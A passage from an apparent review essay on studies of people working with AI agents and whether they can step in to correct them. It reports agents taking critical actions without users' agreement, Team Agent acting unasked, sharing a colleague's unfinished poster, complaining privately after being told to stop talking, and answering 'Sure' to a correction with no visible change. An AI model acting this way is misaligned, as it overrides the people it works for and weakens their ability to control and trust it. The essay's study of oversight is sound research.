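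Users compared the joint result with one an agent had produced alone from the same opening request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the literature sessions. The last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 79%. Some of the advantage may have come from extra information, because the agent working alone learned nothing about the person's wishes beyond the opening request.

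Three of the researchers then searched the records of all 150 sessions for coordination failures. They found communication failures in 65% of the sessions. In 29%, the agent acted without announcing or confirming what it was about to do, and in 18% it took a critical action without the person's agreement.

People made up for some of these failures. The same agent delivered only 74% of its travel plans when a language model played the user and the team had a limit of 30 steps. With real users it delivered every plan, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people's efforts to finish the task. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to how well real people keep work on track.

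Users took between 21% and 32% of their actions directly in the workspace, and the rest were mostly messages to the agent. Shao and colleagues treat this share as a measure of how often people intervened, but it also includes ordinary work. In one travel session, for example, the user searched the internet and looked up distances, neither of which corrected the agent's work.

A smaller test examined control more directly. Twenty professional travel planners and twenty data analysts used two versions of the workspace. In one, the person and the agent had to take turns, and the screen was locked while the agent acted. In the other, both could act freely. In each group, 70% preferred the free version, and average satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 among the travel planners and from 3.55 to 4.25 among the analysts. One participant liked being able to "step in anytime to guide it". However,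 everyone used the turn-taking version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The reported results also don't include how often stepping in prevented or repaired a mistake.

### An agent or a second person: the advertising experiment

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared working with an agent to working with another person. In October 2024, they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared editor with a chat panel. They randomly assigned 1,258 people to work with a GPT-4o agent and paired the rest with one another. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages, but it couldn't submit an ad. Nobody was told who their partner was until afterward, though 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

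| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people in human pairs |
|---|---|
| Ads submitted per person | 50% more |
| Text quality, on a seven-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality, on the same scale | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the ad texts | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text per person | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text work done by the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |

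Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where users saw them almost five million times. The two groups' ads did about equally well. Ads with better text attracted slightly more clicks, but the groups' text quality differed too little to produce a clear difference overall.

The 50% gain is per person. Ju and Aral's figures imply that a person with an agent submitted about 5.8 ads, while each person in a human pair submitted about 3.8, so the pair still produced more in total. Human pairs may also have lost time because both members had to confirm each submission. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much more a person produces with an agent than alone.

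The results on coordination are clearer. People with an agent wrote less and gave more instructions. After they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes, perhaps because they had tried the agent out and decided to let it write more.

People made fewer edits, but this tells us little about control. The text may have needed less correction, people may have asked the agent to make the corrections, or they may have stopped reading closely. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

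Both experiments used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is several generations old. Current agents would probably write better ads and might announce their actions more reliably. The shift from editing to giving instructions seems more likely to last, because people have less reason to edit by hand when the agent writes well.

Unlike the two experiments, *Out of sync* (2026) followed the same people and agents for weeks. It describes 17 teams of undergraduates who worked with an AI teammate in five weekly sessions. Eight teams had a supportive version, and nine had one that challenged their thinking. At first, the teams with the supportive version rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. A study of the first session alone would have found the opposite result on this measure. The ratings describe how students felt about working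 together and don't show whether they could correct the agent.

### A persistent agent in working teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that stayed with its teams for up to five months. Developers at Google built the agent, called Team Agent, to join a team's chat, documents and bug tracker under its own account. It answered requests and also acted without being asked, for example by scheduling meetings or filing bugs. More than 20 teams used it. In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped build it interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams.

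The interviews describe cases in detail but don't show how often problems occur. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The researchers sought out people with both good and bad opinions of it and relied on participants' memories. They group the problems into breakdowns in workflow, in relationships, and in agency and trust.

*Workflow* broke down when the agent missed the team's unwritten rules. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and quoted old or speculative notes as if they were "the law of the land". It also mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions and left comments asking people to fix them. One morning, many developers interrupted their work to deal with these false alarms. In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. It had access to the company's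 structure but didn't recognize that a vice president doesn't normally fix bugs.

*Relationships* broke down because people disagreed about what the agent was and who could give it orders. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some teams gave the agent a name and enjoyed its friendly manner, while others disliked its jokes and praise. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team channel, it complained in a private message, asking him to give such feedback in private. That is an odd response to an order, but one participant was impressed and concluded that the agent had feelings.

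*Agency and trust* suffered when people felt the agent had taken over their space. Several felt watched, and one believed their team was using its chat less. Another described a "bystander effect" in which the agent reacted to a request for help, so colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it, and nobody did.

Settings meant to give people control didn't always do so. The agent was supposed to send private messages only to people who had agreed to them, and each team could keep a list of those people. One participant still received private messages and couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Even when an administrator sets up a permission correctly, the people it affects may not know it exists or how to change it.

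The agent was also useful. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which the technical lead then approved. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. But the tendency to act without being asked that led to these finds also led to the most disruptive mistakes.

Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues could object to what the agent did, but they often couldn't confirm that the objection had worked or cleanly undo the damage. One participant told the agent to respond less often. It answered "Sure," but the participant had no way to see what had changed in its memory. When the agent made a series of wrong edits in a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to separate those edits from everyone else's and reverse them.

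### The accidental blackboard

The software company Thoughtworks put ten engineers in one room in Barcelona for a week and had agents write all the code for a system that helps an airline recover when an aircraft breaks down or a crew member falls ill. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how the agents began to coordinate through their shared code repository, although nobody had planned this.

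The engineers had told the agents to save plans in the repository and update them as they worked. So many agents were changing the code that the *build*, the automated process that assembles and tests a program, kept having problems. To catch problems earlier, the engineers told the agents to share their changes frequently. The agents shared their updated plans along with the code, so each agent could soon see what the others were doing.

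One agent was writing the part of the system that checks whether a recovery plan breaks any rules. Another was writing the part that searches for good plans, which depended on the first part. When one agent marked a line in its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. Once the work was complete, the second agent could read the first agent's notes on how it was done and connect the two parts. The engineers noticed this and began telling an agent to watch the repository and start its next step when a colleague's work arrived.

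Edwards-Alexander recognized the arrangement as a blackboard, the design that Hearsay-II had used for speech recognition. The frequent updates overloaded the build process, so the engineers told the agents to share only larger, finished pieces of work. This reduced the load, but the agents lost the frequent updates they had been using to coordinate. He recommends keeping the coordination record separate from the code, so that a team can update the record often without rebuilding the code. He also doubts that he could reliably get the agents to behave this way again.

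In *Rachel's Ramblings*, Laycock (2026), the company's chief technology officer, gives a less tidy account of what appears to be the same experiment. Laycock says that the team got about 80% of the way and that the build frequently failed. The company had not yet established why. The agents may have interfered with one another's work, the system may not have been divided into separate enough parts, or changes may have arrived faster than the software could test them.

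A build that fails all the time also weakens human control, because people stop investigating the red signal and may miss the next serious fault.

The engineers estimated that they spent two-thirds of their time at a whiteboard, working out what the system should do, and one-third improving the agents' instructions and checks. Much of their influence therefore came before the agents wrote any code. This may be a good use of people's time. The accounts don't record how often someone had to stop an agent during its work, or what happened when they did. There was also no comparison with agents that couldn't see one another's plans. Laycock says the company ran the experiment twice with different teams, but doesn't compare the results.

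### Anthropic's account of its own teams

Anthropic published its account of human-agent teams in June 2026, alongside the release of Claude Tag. Because the company was reporting on how its own staff use the kind of product it sells, the practices it describes are more informative than its claims of success.

One practice at Anthropic is to "work in public". The company sets a few security boundaries that cover whole Slack workspaces, document libraries and meeting transcripts. Inside a boundary, people and agents can generally read everything, and new channels are open by default. Teams also write a roster of what each person and agent is responsible for. Without one, people may run personal agents that duplicate each other's work, for example by tracking the same figures.

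Teams expand an agent's autonomy separately for each type of task. In one example, an engineering leader inherited a long list of unfinished work. One group of agents checked whether anyone was working on each item and estimated how complex the unclaimed ones were. Another group wrote code changes for the simpler items. At first, people reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human judgment. The agents learned to bring such decisions to a person, and the leader gradually allowed them to work on more complex changes. The agents also wrote a weekly report on their mistakes.

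As the agents became more independent, the leader taught them to save people's attention. The agents collected their questions so that a person could answer several at once, and repeated the background each one needed. Some teams have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages should reach people, while others limit how much work agents can do in a day so that people can keep up with the reviews. A daily limit addresses the queue that Anton faces when too many agents need his approval. Batching questions is riskier, because damage may keep growing while a question about it waits for the next batch.

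Anthropic reports that engineers assigned agents 500 bug fixes to handle independently. It doesn't say how many of those fixes failed or had to be reversed, how long comparable fixes took people, or how teams without these practices performed. The account covers output to some extent and how people organized the work in a good deal more detail. Anthropic explains when people reviewed decisions, but not how many bad decisions they caught.

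### Openness, privacy and wrong entries

Anthropic argues that broad access improves agents' work. An agent that has seen the latest meeting notes won't propose a project the team has just dropped, and one that can read other teams' documents may find work that people would have missed. Clear boundaries also help by sparing people from deciding who may see each document. A participant in the Team Agent study said that even engineers couldn't always tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team.

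But permission to read something doesn't imply permission to pass it on. Another participant in that study had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the agent posted a link to it before its owner was ready to show it. Everyone in the conversation belonged to the team, so the agent had breached no security boundary.

To protect privacy, the developers prevented Team Agent from using one-to-one conversations in group chats. This prevented some leaks but made the agent less helpful. People often give a human project manager background in private so that the manager can make better decisions in public, but Team Agent couldn't use private conversations this way. Where one agent served several chats, people worried that it would carry information from a group of 20 into a group of 1,500.

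Too much openness can also leave the agent with less information, because people may not write candidly in public channels. Some participants moved discussions about hiring to private chats where the agent couldn't read them. The inspectors in the Danish labor office had similarly kept useful notes out of files that citizens could read.

Broad access also lets a wrong entry spread further. Suppose Ruth writes "maybe leave out foreign customers?" while planning the migration, then drops the idea without deleting the note. If only the copying agent reads the note and treats it as a decision, the checking agent can still notice that customers are missing. If both agents read it, the checking agent may accept the omission as correct. Sharing more context can make agents more consistent, but it can also make their checks less independent.

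A reasonable compromise is to set separate rules for what an agent may read, what it may repeat, and what it may treat as a decision. Ruth's agents could read her planning notes for background but act only on entries she has marked as decided. People could discuss sensitive matters in private and post only the outcome and a short reason on the board. None of these studies tested such rules, and people would have to keep the markings up to date. Even so, the rules would address both the poster and the old notes, which a single boundary around the whole workspace does not.

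### What the studies recorded about stepping in

The studies broadly agree that people need to know what an agent is about to do, and that agents often fail to tell them. The studies also provide some support for increasing an agent's freedom gradually. Anthropic says it does this, and several Team Agent users wished their agent had started with less freedom.

Two studies conflict on how much initiative an agent should take. In Collaborative Gym, successful sessions often included an agent that asked questions and offered suggestions. In the Team Agent study, unrequested suggestions annoyed people and sometimes created work. The setting probably explains much of the difference. A person planning a trip with one agent wants its attention, while a suggestion in a team chat interrupts everyone, and the conversation may have been going well without it.

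There is much less evidence on whether people could change what an agent was doing.

| Study | What it recorded about stepping in | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The share of users' actions that took place directly in the workspace | How many of these corrected a mistake |
| Ju and Aral | The number of edits people made to the text | Whether those edits fixed errors, and whether the agent changed them back |
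| Qadri and colleagues | People's accounts of telling the agent to stop or respond less | Whether its behavior changed, and for how long |
| Edwards-Alexander and Laycock | How people directed the agents, and that the build often failed | How quickly anyone noticed and repaired a failure |
| Anthropic | When people reviewed agents' decisions | How many bad decisions they caught |

The studies of designers in Figma went further by counting how often people stepped in and describing what they did, but they didn't measure how much harm those interventions prevented either.

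Ju and Aral's data may already contain some of the missing answers. Their software recorded almost 1.9 million text edits and the time of each. Researchers could look for cases in which a person corrected the agent's text, then check whether the correction survived until the ad was submitted. They would need a new experiment with planted errors to measure how long people take to notice a fault. It would record when the person first sees the error, when the agent stops, and how much of the damage the person manages to undo.
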